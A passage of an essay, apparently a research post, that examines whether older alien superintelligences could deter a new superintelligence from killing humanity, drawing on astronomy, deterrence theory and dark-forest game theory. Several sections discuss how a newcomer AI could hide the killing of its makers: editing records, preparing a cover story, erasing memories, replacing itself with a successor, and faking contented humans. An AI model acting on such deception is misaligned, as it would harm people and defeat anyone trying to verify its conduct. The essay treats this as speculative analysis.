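The elder holds 1,331 times as much space as the newcomer, but most of it is far from the frontier. Within 10,000 light years of the meeting point, the elder holds only about 7 per cent more than the newcomer. Within 100,000 light years, a region that includes everything the newcomer owns, the elder's advantage is still less than 4 to 1. Supplies travelling at half the speed of light would take 200,000 years to arrive from the edge of that region. The elder would probably win a long enough war, but the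 two sides would start it nearly equal in strength.

The model ignores the clumping of matter into galaxies, which would leave mostly empty space between two points this far apart. It lets each side use new territory immediately, and it leaves out allies, differences in speed and decisions about how much to devote to weapons. It also ignores the delay before either side sees what the other is doing, and the expansion of space, although expansion hardly matters over such a short distance.

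The most important assumption is that the newcomer expands. If it stayed in one solar system, the elder would arrive after about 199,000 years with a territory 600,000 light years in radius, and the newcomer would have almost nothing by comparison. A newcomer that expects a powerful neighbour therefore has a reason to grow as early and as fast as it can. The resources for early growth would have to come from its own solar system, where humans live. This is a problem for the cosmic-host argument, according to which fear of elders may make a superintelligence restrained.

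### If there is no ceiling

If ability could keep growing forever, older superintelligences would stay ahead of newer ones, though the series above shows that their lead might be small. A large lead would make premise 3 secure, but the newcomer would then find it harder to predict what the older ones wanted.

To be deterred, a new superintelligence has to know which acts an older one would punish, and in particular whether the older one cares about what happens to humans. It could be sure of losing a conflict without knowing this, just as a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to guess any of the grandmaster's moves.

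*Can Intelligence Explode?* gives some reason to doubt that a new superintelligence could know what older ones want. As a society of artificial minds speeds up, outsiders first fall behind in studying it and eventually can measure only its coarse statistical properties. Perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so a very advanced civilisation might become increasingly hard to distinguish from noise. The paper does argue that one motive should remain predictable. Where many minds compete, those that seek resources should spread, and they would limit their hostility only when that served their interests. A newcomer could infer from this that older superintelligences want its matter and energy, but not how they regard a small biological species.

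Bostrom is more hopeful about prediction because he expects a superintelligence to be better than we are at working out the cosmic norms. It probably will be, but here we need to compare the newcomer with minds that may be as far above it as it is above us, rather than with humans.

The newcomer could try to overcome the difficulty by building a detailed model of an elder, as 9-tsiak does in Alexander's story. But the short reference page *distant SIs* warns that if an AI simulates a hostile superintelligence, the simulated mind might "break out of the box". It recommends building AIs that don't think about aliens at all, if possible. The risk should be greatest when the elder is much cleverer than the mind trying to contain it, so a cautious newcomer might settle for a crude guess about the elders it has most reason to fear.

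An elder could solve the problem by announcing its rules in terms any newcomer would understand. Strength would help, because a more capable mind should be better at making itself clear to a less capable one. But nobody on Earth has detected such an announcement. Without one, a newcomer could most easily predict elders that are only moderately ahead of it, which are also the ones it could most realistically hope to resist.

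### What can the weaker side threaten?

Even a large advantage in resources may not be enough if the weaker side can do terrible damage. Luke Perrin, another commenter on *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, argued that much depends on the technology of war and described three possibilities.

| How easy it is to ruin a star system | What the weaker side can threaten | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, even when a rival defends it | To ruin its own systems and 99 per cent of its rival's | A roughly equal split |
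| Easy at home but hard elsewhere | To ruin its own systems, which its rival wants | The stronger side can probably extort resources |
| Hard everywhere | Nothing | The weaker side uses what it can until its rival arrives |

Other readers disagreed about which of these is most realistic. moridinamael argued that attack would always be much easier than defence, since even humans can make ballistic hydrogen bombs. Perrin replied that most of a star system's resources are in the star itself, and that he knew of no way to burn up a star's energy quickly. EGI thought that powerful lasers could destroy ordinary missiles at several times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and that lasers powered by a few per cent of a star's output would stop any craft that humans can currently envision.

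Much faster weapons could change this. A one-kilogram projectile at 30 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as a one-megaton bomb, and at 99 per cent it carries about 130 times as much. A faster projectile also gives less warning, because it follows more closely behind the light that reveals it. A defender that spotted the projectile one light year away would have more than two years to respond in the slower case and less than four days in the faster one. EGI favoured the defence but left open whether it could cope with such weapons.

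moridinamael thinks the weaker side could fire so many projectiles that stopping them would take more energy than the targets were worth. The stronger side might then prefer to give up a share of its territory, even if the weaker side couldn't break through. But the attacker also uses resources to make and fire the projectiles, so the tactic works only if attacking takes few resources compared with defending.

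Neither extreme gives premise 3 much support. If ruining star systems is easy, an elder can hurt a newcomer without being stronger, but the newcomer can hurt it in return. The elder could then lose most of what it owns by punishing the newcomer for killing humans. It might do better to strike without warning while the newcomer was young, whatever the newcomer had done, as in the annihilation version. If defence is easy, a newcomer that has had time to fortify its home can probably keep it. Overwhelming punishment is most credible when the elder can break the newcomer's defences but not vice versa. That would require either much better technology, which a ceiling on technology rules out, or far greater forces at the frontier, which would probably take a long time to assemble under the two-sphere model.

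### Superintelligences with a border

Nate Soares expects the second of these outcomes, in which defence is strong. He thinks that spacefaring civilisations with their own superintelligences would all have reached the highest possible level of technology by the time they met. Neither side could easily destroy a rival that held many galaxies, so each would gain more from trade and negotiation than from a long war. Force would still matter because it would back the treaties that kept each side within its own territory.

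Soares also argues that elders near us shouldn't have an enormous head start. If aliens that expand at close to the speed of light had begun a billion years before us and less than a billion light years away, they would probably be here already. So the head start, in years, of any we haven't met should be smaller than their distance in light years. He guesses that the nearest are more than 100 million light years away, and that a superintelligence from Earth could end up with a region about 250 million light years in radius.

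A border of this kind limits how far a newcomer can expand and could keep it out of a great many galaxies, but it doesn't protect the people on Earth. A newcomer that killed everyone on Earth in its first week would meet the same neighbours at the same frontier, and lose the same galaxies to them, as one that looked after everyone for ever. The neighbours could deter the killing only by treating these two newcomers differently because of what happened on one planet at least 250 million years before they met.

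## Could elders see what a newcomer does?

Premise 4 of the cosmic-host argument is that elders can learn what the newcomer does. They might learn that a new superintelligence exists, that it is expanding, or how it treated its makers. Under this argument, humans are protected only if elders can learn how the newcomer treated its makers, which is much harder to see from a distance than expansion. *ASI Game Theory* doesn't distinguish between the three.

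### What shows from a distance

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) explains that a civilisation must dispose of as much energy as it collects, most naturally at mid-infrared wavelengths, roughly 10 to 50 times as long as those of visible light. A superintelligence that surrounded its star with solar collectors would therefore dim the star and add an infrared glow from waste heat. Astronomers call this a Dyson sphere, even if the collectors are separate satellites. Large collectors might also make the star flicker as they passed in front of it.

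A newcomer that had built nothing large would be almost invisible to instruments like ours. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) examines how far away present-day technology could detect Earth's own signs of technology. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) considers an astronomer using its infrared method from the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy about 160,000 light years away. That astronomer could confidently detect humanity only after humans had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light years of the Sun. Enclosing the Sun alone would fall short by a factor of about ten. So far humans have put about a tenth of a square kilometre of solar panels into space, which give off some 40 megawatts of heat.

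Radio leakage depends on how a civilisation communicates. A newcomer that used cables and narrow laser beams could leak less radio than the humans who built it.

| What an elder might want to know | What it might see | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a superintelligence exists | Radio leakage, orbiting structures, extra infrared light | A biological civilisation with similar technology |
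| Whether it is expanding | The same signs around more and more stars | Natural dust, if the elder sees only a blur |
| Whether it killed its makers | Changes in the atmosphere, city lights going out, radio silence | War, natural disaster, emigration or new technology |

Even a civilisation's violent end might be hard to recognise. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) considers a global nuclear war, which would produce a flash of gamma rays, then a glow in the air and a loss of ozone. But explosions at ground level would throw up dust that hides these signs. Astronomers who hadn't studied the planet beforehand would see only an extremely dusty atmosphere. To identify a nuclear war, they would have to catch several independent signs in quick succession.

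A superintelligence could act much less conspicuously. If a disease killed everyone while the machines kept running, the air would contain much the same gases and the lights might stay on. Even if Earth went dark and silent, an elder wouldn't know why.

An elder could more easily see a Dyson sphere around the Sun, but this would reveal little about the people inside it. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a sphere that left humans their sunlight would have almost exactly the same infrared glow as one that froze them.

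### How long the news takes

The two-sphere example from the previous section shows how slowly elders would learn anything. The elder is a million years older than the newcomer and began 600,000 light years away, and both expand at half the speed of light. When the newcomer is born, the elder's frontier is 100,000 light years from the newcomer's home. Light from the birth travels towards a frontier that is itself approaching, so they meet after

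100,000 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 66,700 years.

The frontier is then 66,700 light years away, and a reply at the speed of light takes as long again to arrive.

| Years after the newcomer's birth | What happens |
|---|---|
| 66,700 | Light from the birth reaches the elder's frontier |
| 88,900 | A light-speed reply reaches the edge of the newcomer's territory |
| 100,000 | The two frontiers meet |
| 133,300 | The reply reaches the newcomer's home |
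| 200,000 | The elder's ships reach the newcomer's home, if nothing stops them |

If the newcomer killed its makers in its first week, the light from the killing would reach the elder within a week of the light from the newcomer's birth. The killing would already be 66,700 years old by then, so the elder could punish the newcomer but would be too late to warn it or intervene.

The news wouldn't bring the elder's ships any sooner, because they were already coming at full speed. Only something that travels at or near the speed of light, such as a message or a powerful beam, could arrive ahead of them. The elder's forces at the frontier would also have to act on standing orders, because if they asked the elder's original home for instructions, they would wait more than a million years for an answer.

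The delay weakens the threat most for a newcomer that cares less about later years. If it gave each year 0.01 per cent less weight than the year before, a loss after 133,300 years would count for less than two millionths as much as the same loss today. A newcomer that valued all years equally would care just as much about the later loss, but it could use the delay to expand, fortify its home or move whatever it valued most.

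These distances also favor the argument. If the elder's frontier began 100 million light years from the newcomer, in line with Soares's guess, every date in the table would be a thousand times later, even before allowing for cosmic expansion.

To make out details a kilometre wide on a planet 66,700 light years away, an elder would need an array of mirrors spread over about twice the distance from Earth to the Sun, because a telescope's sharpness depends on its width. To receive roughly one photon per second from each square kilometre of sunlit ground, the array would need a total mirror area a little over ten times that of Earth's disc. A mind that can enclose stars could probably build this, but it would also have to block out the Sun's glare, follow a turning planet and be watching the right planet before the killing began. At 100 million light years, collecting the same light would take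 more than two million times the mirror area.

So an elder could in principle see the killing, but it would need a very large instrument and some reason to point it at Earth.

### What human searches have found

Astronomers have looked for the waste heat of civilisations that use much of a galaxy's starlight. Whole galaxies are good targets because settlement should be quick by astronomical standards. Curtis and colleagues note that even settlers travelling at 0.1% to 1% of the speed of light could span a galaxy in about 1 to 100 million years. Almost every galaxy should therefore be either unsettled or fully settled.

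The main difficulty is that warm dust looks much like waste heat, and astronomers have dealt with this in different ways. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) looked for the reddest galaxies in data from WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) set an upper limit on waste heat for each galaxy by treating all its light at the longer infrared wavelengths as possible waste heat. Curtis and colleagues instead modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole, then checked whether adding a Dyson-sphere component improved the fit. In tests on 1,419 artificial cases, their method could detect swarms that absorbed as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in old,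 quiet galaxies, but needed about 20 per cent in spirals that were still forming stars.

Radio astronomers have found no technosignatures either. *An Extragalactic Widefield Search for Technosignatures with the Murchison Widefield Array* (2024) reports a search for transmitters in other galaxies. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) uses counts of known radio sources to set an upper limit on how many could be artificial.

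| Search | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | About 100,000 galaxies | None turns more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared light; 50 are bright enough to be consistent with more than 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 galaxies | At most about 1 in 6,500 could have very large amounts of waste heat |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 galaxies | No waste heat found; fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that absorb a quarter of the starlight |
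| *An Extragalactic Widefield Search* | 1,317 galaxies | No signals, with limits on transmitter power of around 10²² watts, about a 40,000th of the Sun's output |
| *Artificial Broadcasts* | Counts of radio sources | At most one in a million moderately large galaxies has artificial radio emission on the scale of a whole galaxy's power |

The figure of 1 in 6,500 comes from the size of the sample. If a search of *N* galaxies finds no cases, the 95 per cent upper limit on the fraction of galaxies that are cases is about 3/*N*. Curtis and colleagues object that Huang and colleagues excluded galaxies whose colours suggest an active black hole or a burst of star formation, and that this could also exclude a galaxy with a civilisation. Huang and colleagues had anticipated this and found that the limit hardly changed when they put those galaxies back.

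The best-known recent candidates for Dyson spheres come from Project Hephaistos, a search led from Uppsala University in Sweden. In 2024 its astronomers examined about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and picked out seven that gave off more mid-infrared light than expected. All seven were M dwarfs, which are small, cool, red stars. Partial Dyson spheres absorbing about 7 to 17 per cent of the starlight would fit the measurements.

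Other astronomers soon suspected that the extra light came from distant, dusty galaxies that happened to lie behind the stars. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G, and *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) followed up on the one near G. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars looked like ordinary M dwarfs and showed no sign of being young, as stars with so much dust usually are. They also studied three similar stars, H, I and J, whose infrared signals had been too weak for the original list.

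Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then checked whether the infrared light really came from the positions of the stars. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to photograph candidates D and E much more sharply. Of the original seven, five now have a background source that accounts for the extra light:

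| Candidate | What the follow-up found |
|---|---|
| A | A nearby radio source, which suggests a background galaxy |
| B and C | Strong evidence of a background source |
| D and E | A background galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star |
| F | Marginal evidence of a background source |
| G | A background galaxy with an active black hole, which supplies most of the extra infrared light |

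Ren and colleagues found no obvious contamination at candidate D, but the Webb results later explained that candidate, so the lack of obvious contamination at candidate I is now weak evidence for a Dyson sphere. Zackrisson and colleagues think it entirely possible that faint, dusty galaxies explain all seven original candidates.

The original team had underestimated the risk of such coincidences. It applied the odds of a chance alignment to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, and so expected two or three cases. But some of those stars may have been detectable only because a background galaxy added its light. Across all 5 million stars, the same odds give about 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues consider that figure too high, since other checks would have removed many of them.

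These null results are good evidence that few nearby galaxies contain civilisations that turn a large share of the starlight into warm infrared radiation. They are much weaker evidence against the quiet elders discussed earlier because, as Curtis and colleagues note, this kind of search can detect only energy use about 20 orders of magnitude beyond humanity's. Most infrared surveys could also miss very cold machinery. However, Curtis and colleagues describe a 2016 search by Brian Lacki that covered about three million galaxies and found none that were completely enclosed and radiating at just above the temperature of empty space.

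The surveys are also out of date, and better telescopes can't fix that. Light from a typical galaxy in the sample that Huang and colleagues used left it nearly 300 million years ago. An elder could have settled the whole galaxy in less time than that.

### Ways round the distance

An elder could avoid the delay by having a probe in the Solar System before the newcomer was built. The settlement times above suggest that an old elder in our galaxy would have had plenty of time to send one to every star. In the two-sphere example, a probe launched when the elder was born would have had to travel at 60 per cent of the speed of light, slightly faster than the frontier, to arrive before the newcomer's birth.

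A probe that only watched would give the elder a much clearer view, but its reports could travel no faster than the light from the events. Punishment within days or years would require an armed probe. The probe would have to stay hidden for perhaps millions of years and then defeat a superintelligence with whatever it carried or could build locally. Its best chance would be in the newcomer's first days, before the newcomer had shown how it would behave. If the probe waited to find out, the newcomer would have time to grow stronger and search for it. For the threat to constrain the newcomer, the newcomer would also have to fear such a probe without any evidence that one existed.

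An elder could instead wait until contact and inspect the newcomer's records. By then the newcomer would have had up to 100,000 years to edit its files, clear away ruins and prepare a cover story. It might also see the elder coming. If the elder's territory were conspicuous, the newcomer could see the frontier from the beginning of its own existence, though only as the frontier had looked 200,000 years earlier.

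The newcomer couldn't change light that had already left, though. In the 33,300 years between first seeing the newcomer and meeting its frontier, the elder would see the first 50,000 years of the newcomer's history, at one and a half times normal speed because the elder was moving towards it. An elder that kept those observations could compare them with the newcomer's account, but they would help only if they were sharp enough to show what had happened to the makers. A related problem, raised in the forum post *What can we say about the cosmic host*, is that civilisations may find it hard to verify commitments about what happens deep inside each other's territory. They might have to limit their agreements to things they can check at the border.

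Yudkowsky and Soares suggest more direct checks. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly supervise building a third AI that both trust. If this worked, an elder could ask the newcomer what it had done and verify the answer.

*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* objects that this assumes the two minds are roughly equal. A newcomer that opened its mind to a stranger could expose its abilities, goals and exploitable weaknesses. A more advanced stranger could also fake trustworthiness. The post therefore predicts that a cautious newcomer would refuse.

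That objection is less convincing if the elder is as strong as premise 3 requires. Such an elder could demand to inspect the newcomer's mind, and treat a refusal as an admission of guilt, without being inspected itself. But an inspection shows only the mind's current state, and a newcomer could have erased its memories of the killing or replaced itself with a successor that never had them. The elder would then have to decide whether to punish a mind for a gap in its memory.

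Mutual inspection could also remove the reason for sparing humans. As the post acknowledges, a newcomer that could inspect an alien superintelligence might find that the alien was also misaligned and didn't care what happened to anyone's makers. Sparing humans as a hedge against a stricter neighbour would then lose much of its value.

### Faking contented makers

The post's preferred evidence is instead the newcomer's makers. A living, flourishing humanity would show that the newcomer could restrain itself and tolerate weaker beings, without the newcomer having to expose its mind. The post suggests that such evidence might be difficult to fake without actually looking after the humans.

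The post then raises a serious objection to its own proposal, which is that a distant observer might find it very hard to judge the well-being of an unfamiliar species. A friend of the author asked what would happen if humans were "just nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras". If checking is hard and faking is easy, the newcomer might do better to kill everyone and fabricate the evidence. Elders that expected this might stop asking for evidence, and the newcomer would then have no reason to provide it. The author has no strong reply and concedes that this is one of the weaker parts of the argument. The post's best answer is that a newcomer that really did look after its makers would want to make this easy to verify, and might welcome outside observers or build durable records.

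We can write the newcomer's choice as a simple comparison. Let *c* be what it would spend on really looking after humans, *f* what it would spend on a convincing fake, *d* the chance that elders would discover and punish the fake, and *L* the resulting loss. Honest treatment is the better choice if

*c* < *f* + *dL*.

Even poor verification might be enough, because humans need so little compared with what a superintelligence could own. If *L* were a billion times *c*, a newcomer that faked would lose more than it gained on average once the chance of discovery was slightly more than one in a billion, even if the fake itself took no resources. This assumes that the newcomer acts on such tiny chances, which a later section discusses. It also assumes that elders keep checking, because *d* falls to zero if they give up.

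How well humans would be protected depends on what the elders check. Faking the existence of billions of people should be harder than faking their happiness, so a newcomer might keep humans alive in miserable conditions. It could also store human genetic information, kill everyone and grow a new population shortly before contact. Elders would then meet real humans, perhaps even contented ones, and would need old observations or reliable records to discover the gap.

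The newcomer could make its case more convincing by being generous. According to the post, keeping humans alive may take too little effort to reveal much about a superintelligence's character, just as a small donation reveals little about a billionaire's. Giving humans a large share of its resources would be a stronger signal, but it would also raise *c*, so the newcomer would gain more by successfully faking generosity.

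## Would elders punish a newcomer, and for what?

Suppose an elder can reach Earth, can do serious damage there, and knows that a new superintelligence has killed everyone. According to premise 5 of the cosmic-host argument, the elder would punish the newcomer for the killing, and would have treated it better if it had let humans live. But the elder might not care about the killing, or might attack regardless of what the newcomer had done.

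### What a deterrent threat needs

Deterrence means using a threat to persuade someone not to act. Much of the theory comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to prevent a nuclear attack by making sure it could devastate the attacker in return. For a threat to work, the other side must know about it, believe it, and expect better treatment if it complies.

An elder that has sent no message can deter a newcomer only if the newcomer guesses its rule, as a visitor to a strange country might guess that murder is illegal there. But an elder that wanted newcomers to spare their makers would have good reason to tell them so, since a message takes far less energy than a war and might save the makers. It might keep quiet because it was afraid of revealing its position, or because it cared more about catching offenders than about preventing offences. Unless one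 of these reasons applies, the silence is some evidence that no elder nearby has such a rule.

Credibility is a problem because the punishment would come after the humans were dead. The elder would use up resources, and perhaps put itself in danger, without saving anyone. It might carry out the threat anyway for one of these reasons:

- The punishment would remove a dangerous neighbour.
- Other newcomers would see the punishment and behave better.
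- The elder had committed itself in advance, perhaps by building weapons that retaliate automatically.

Punishing one newcomer deters others only if they are near enough to see it and can tell what the offence was. From a distance, an elder enforcing a law might look like an elder stealing a star. An advance commitment to punish deters only a newcomer that knows about it. Refusing to trade is a more credible threat than war because it takes little effort, but the elder would lose its own gains from trade, and the newcomer might not want to trade.

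The newcomer also needs some assurance that good behaviour will keep it safe. During the Cold War, each side could see every day that the other had not attacked. A newcomer on Earth has never seen an elder leave a well-behaved superintelligence alone, and the best-known theory about dangerous elders implies that no elder would.

### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's novel compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters, each of whom moves silently and shoots anyone he finds. Naudé sets out the reasoning behind the comparison, which runs roughly as follows:

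1. All civilisations need resources, and resources are finite.
2. No civilisation can be certain of another's intentions, because they are so different and so far apart. Liu's readers know this as the suspicion chain.
3. A civilisation that is weak now may become stronger than its neighbours very quickly, in a "technology explosion".
4. A civilisation that finds another should therefore destroy it before it becomes dangerous.
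5. Civilisations that understand this will hide, which is why we see nobody.

Step 3 fits a new superintelligence unusually well. An elder that noticed one being born would be watching a technology explosion take place.

Naudé supports step 4 with a simple game based on work by Yasser (2020). An alien civilisation has found Earth and can strike or do nothing. If it does nothing, Earth has the same choice. A civilisation that is destroyed gets −1, one that destroys the other gets some positive amount *v* for removing a possible threat, and both get 0 if neither strikes. Earth would strike if it had the chance, because *v* is more than 0. The alien civilisation can foresee this, so it strikes first.

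The conclusion depends on ignoring the downsides of striking. Let *k* be the resources a strike uses plus the danger it creates for the attacker. Striking is now worth *v* − *k*. If *k* is larger than *v*, Earth would gain nothing by striking, so the alien has no reason to strike first, and both sides leave each other alone. We therefore can't use the game to determine whether a dark forest exists until we know how dangerous it is to strike.

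Naudé recognises part of this problem. He notes that a civilisation would be careful about striking in case it gave away its own position. He also warns that the hypothesis may project human fears onto artificial minds, which haven't been through the evolutionary pressures that shaped ours and may prefer to cooperate with one another or keep apart.

### If elders strike every newcomer

If the hypothesis is right and elders destroy every newcomer they find, a newcomer that believed this would try to stay hidden and to become strong enough to survive if it was found. Naudé similarly suggests that humanity might keep radio silence, and that it should speed up AI development and maintain economic growth so that it can defend itself.

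Neither hiding nor arming gives a newcomer any reason to spare humans, who may even get in the way. The newcomer might also stop listening for messages from space. Naudé raises the possibility of a hostile superintelligence attacking by broadcasting computer code that takes over any machine that runs it, or instructions for building a bomb disguised as something useful. A newcomer that feared this would be wise to ignore unexpected messages, including any that set out an elder's rules.

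Some dark forest elders might be more selective about whom they attack. Naudé cites a warning by Seth Baum and colleagues (2011) that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, because aliens might strike first to stop us becoming a threat. A newcomer could avoid that danger by expanding slowly, so the threat of attack would deter growth.

### The dangers of striking first

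Korhonen (2013), the main critic of pre-emptive strikes, argues in *MAD with aliens?* that a civilisation gains no security by destroying one that could never harm it. If the other civilisation could harm it, the attacker has to fear retaliation if the attack fails. The title refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

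An attacker would have to find every important target using old information. Even if a million civilisations were spread evenly through our galaxy, they would be about 200 light years apart on average. The attacker would see its target as it was 200 years earlier, and its weapons would take at least another 200 years to arrive. By then the target might have much better weapons, or colonies the attacker didn't know about.

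A few survivors could also undo the attack. If 5,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, they would reach 7 billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives a little over 700 years, which would need a growth rate of about 2 per cent, but either period is very short for a civilisation that wants to be safe for ever.)

He puts these difficulties into a formula for the chance that someone strikes back:

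*P*(punished) = 1 − *P*(identified) × *P*(hit) × *P*(destroyed) × *P*(no one else)

The attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies the right targets, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no other civilisation to fear. If each of these four conditions has a probability of 95 per cent, the chance of punishment is 18.5 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 34 per cent, and even at 99 per cent each, it is about 4 per cent.

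The formula probably overstates the danger, because it counts every failure as a counterattack. Some survivors would be too weak to retaliate, or too afraid of drawing attention. If only one failure in ten led to a counterattack, the 18.5 per cent figure would fall below 2 per cent.

*Colder Wars* takes the opposite view, that mutual deterrence will not work in space and pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) gives another motive for striking first. A civilisation moving at close to the speed of light relative to the galaxy might have very little warning of a threat, so it would have strong reason to hide, or to send out probes that destroy possible enemies in advance. The idea that such probes explain why we see no sign of other civilisations is called the Berserker hypothesis.

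The disagreement depends largely on whether a civilisation that is attacked can keep enough weapons safe to retaliate. A civilisation on one planet probably couldn't, but one that had spread across thousands of comets and asteroids, with armed ships hidden among them, would be much harder to destroy. A newcomer could spread out like this quite quickly. Korhonen's argument therefore works well for two established powers but less well for an elder that notices a superintelligence in its first weeks, if any elder is close enough to do so.

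### Unseen witnesses

An attacker also has to consider civilisations it hasn't noticed. Korhonen argues that any that witnessed the attack might attack it to protect themselves, because they wouldn't want a neighbour that commits interstellar genocide. These witnesses might be related to the victim, or even to the attacker.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and found that ten assume a known set of players. Dam's own model drops this assumption. A civilisation that wants to survive for as long as possible has found a neighbour, and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Others that it hasn't noticed may attack it, help it or strike the neighbour. Suppose that one course would give it *m* more time steps of survival, on average, than another if nobody else acted. Dam proves that this course remains better, whatever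 else the civilisation believes, only if it thinks the chance that an unseen party will act is no more than

*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of time steps after the first, and *a* is the chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks. The threshold is always below one half.

In Dam's main example, the neighbour is certain to keep attacking, and each attack has a 99 per cent chance of success. The civilisation's own strikes work 90 per cent of the time, and *a* is 0.9. Over two later steps, the civilisation survives an average of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does neither. Even against such an aggressive neighbour, the case for striking is secure only if the chance of outside involvement is below about 45 per cent. Over 200 later steps, that threshold falls to 4 per cent.

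If the neighbour were humanity, each human attack had only a 1 per cent chance of destroying the newcomer, and the other numbers stayed the same, striking humans would add just 0.007 steps over two later steps, and the threshold would be 0.8 per cent. A newcomer with little to fear from humans could therefore be deterred from striking them by a slight suspicion that elders were watching.

However, it would do so only if it thought that elders would object to the killing. Unseen parties might reward a strike as easily as punish it, and Dam doesn't recommend a course of action. A strike can also protect the attacker by accident. In one of Dam's examples, it reveals the attacker to a weak enemy, which attacks at once. A much stronger enemy then thinks its target is less likely to still be there, and goes elsewhere. The original attacker survives for an average of 4.87 steps out of seven, compared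 with 1.97 if it does nothing. A newcomer therefore needs some idea of what unseen elders want to know whether they are a reason to spare humans.

### What a silent sky suggests

Human survival is some evidence against the existence of very old elders that destroy everyone. Korhonen points out that a hostile civilisation a billion years old would have had time to put automated sentinels around most of the galaxy's stars. Waiting for a species to develop technology before attacking it would be a serious mistake, so such elders should have destroyed life on Earth long ago. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if life on Earth had been destroyed, but it still counts against our region being full of such elders.

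If elders prevented anyone from expanding and kept themselves hidden, their region would be as silent as an empty one, so we can't tell from silence alone which kind we live in.

Elders that enforced only a rule against killing one's makers would let other superintelligences expand, so we might expect to see large, busy civilisations whose makers were still alive. We don't see any, but this is only weak evidence against such elders, since civilisations of any kind may be rare or too far away to see.

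In a 2024 argument summarised by Dam, Karim Jebari and Andrea Asker say that seeing one nearby civilisation would suggest that there are many others and that some mechanism keeps them from attacking one another. They leave open what the mechanism would be.

### Where shared rules might come from

Bostrom describes several ways members of a cosmic host could share norms. They might want the same things because similar forces shaped them. Every sufficiently enlightened mind may reach the same values, or societies that can redesign themselves and consult AI advisers may settle into similar arrangements. Humans haven't converged like this, but he thinks that is only weak evidence against the idea, because such technology would change our circumstances so much.

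Norms could also develop between members that physically interact, as they do between people and between countries. Members that never meet might predict one another's choices and act on those predictions, as the next section discusses. Even enemies might want a common rule. Bostrom gives the example of two countries at war that both wish an arbitrator would force them to stop.

These mechanisms make it more plausible that elders have rules, but none leads directly to a rule about how a superintelligence treats its makers. Neighbours mostly need rules about what they do to one another, such as where their borders lie and which weapons they may build, whereas a superintelligence's treatment of its makers is an internal matter. Human countries had rules about ambassadors and the conduct of war long before the Genocide Convention of 1948 required them to prevent and punish genocide within their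 own borders, and they have enforced that duty very unevenly.

The forum post from March 2026 that laid out Bostrom's assumptions as a ladder also challenges most of its rungs:

| Assumption | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Elders are rational in a sense we would recognise | Living things can thrive by using simple rules that suit their surroundings, without bargaining or modelling anyone |
| They can coordinate | A treaty that takes thousands of years to negotiate would have to be very simple |
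| They have preferences about the wider cosmos | Some might not care what happens elsewhere, or might lie dormant until the universe is cooler and computing takes less energy |
| Their preferences bind others | The host might include only a small part of all advanced civilisations |
| A superintelligence can discover them | Thinking alone may not reveal whether a host exists, let alone what it wants |

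The post nevertheless suggests five principles that very different minds might accept if they were reflective and cooperative: forming accurate beliefs, giving some weight to every being that matters morally, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, cooperating with others whose choices are linked to theirs, and avoiding irreversible harm. Giving weight to every such being and avoiding irreversible harm would both count against exterminating humanity, but they would count equally against exterminating elephants. The principles give humans no extra protection for having built the newcomer.

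The post's distinction between a norm and domination also affects how well a rule would work. A newcomer has some chance of working out a norm that many elders share, because it would have to suit most of them. But such a norm is hard to enforce, because each elder would rather let another fight the offender. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that an elder loses half as much by punishing the offender as it gains from having the offender punished, and that one punisher is enough. In the standard solution, where all the elders choose independently and use the same strategy, the chance that nobody acts is 25 per cent with two elders and 46 per cent with ten.

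A single dominant elder can't leave punishment to anyone else, which makes its threat more credible. But its rule may reflect preferences that nobody else shares, so a newcomer would find that rule much harder to guess.

### Three candidate rules

Writers on the cosmic host have discussed at least three rules that elders might enforce:

| Rule | Why elders might want it | Would it protect humans? |
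|---|---|---|
| Do not expand | It leaves more space and energy for them | No |
| Do not threaten others | It keeps them safe | Only if they count humans among the "others", or treat the killing as a sign of danger |
| Do not destroy your progenitors | They sympathise with makers, or distrust anyone who kills them | Yes, although it might not guarantee a good life |

Elders would have the simplest motive for enforcing the rule against expansion, because any elder that wants resources loses some when a newcomer takes them. This rule is also the easiest to check from a distance. But a newcomer could obey it and still convert the whole Earth into computers.

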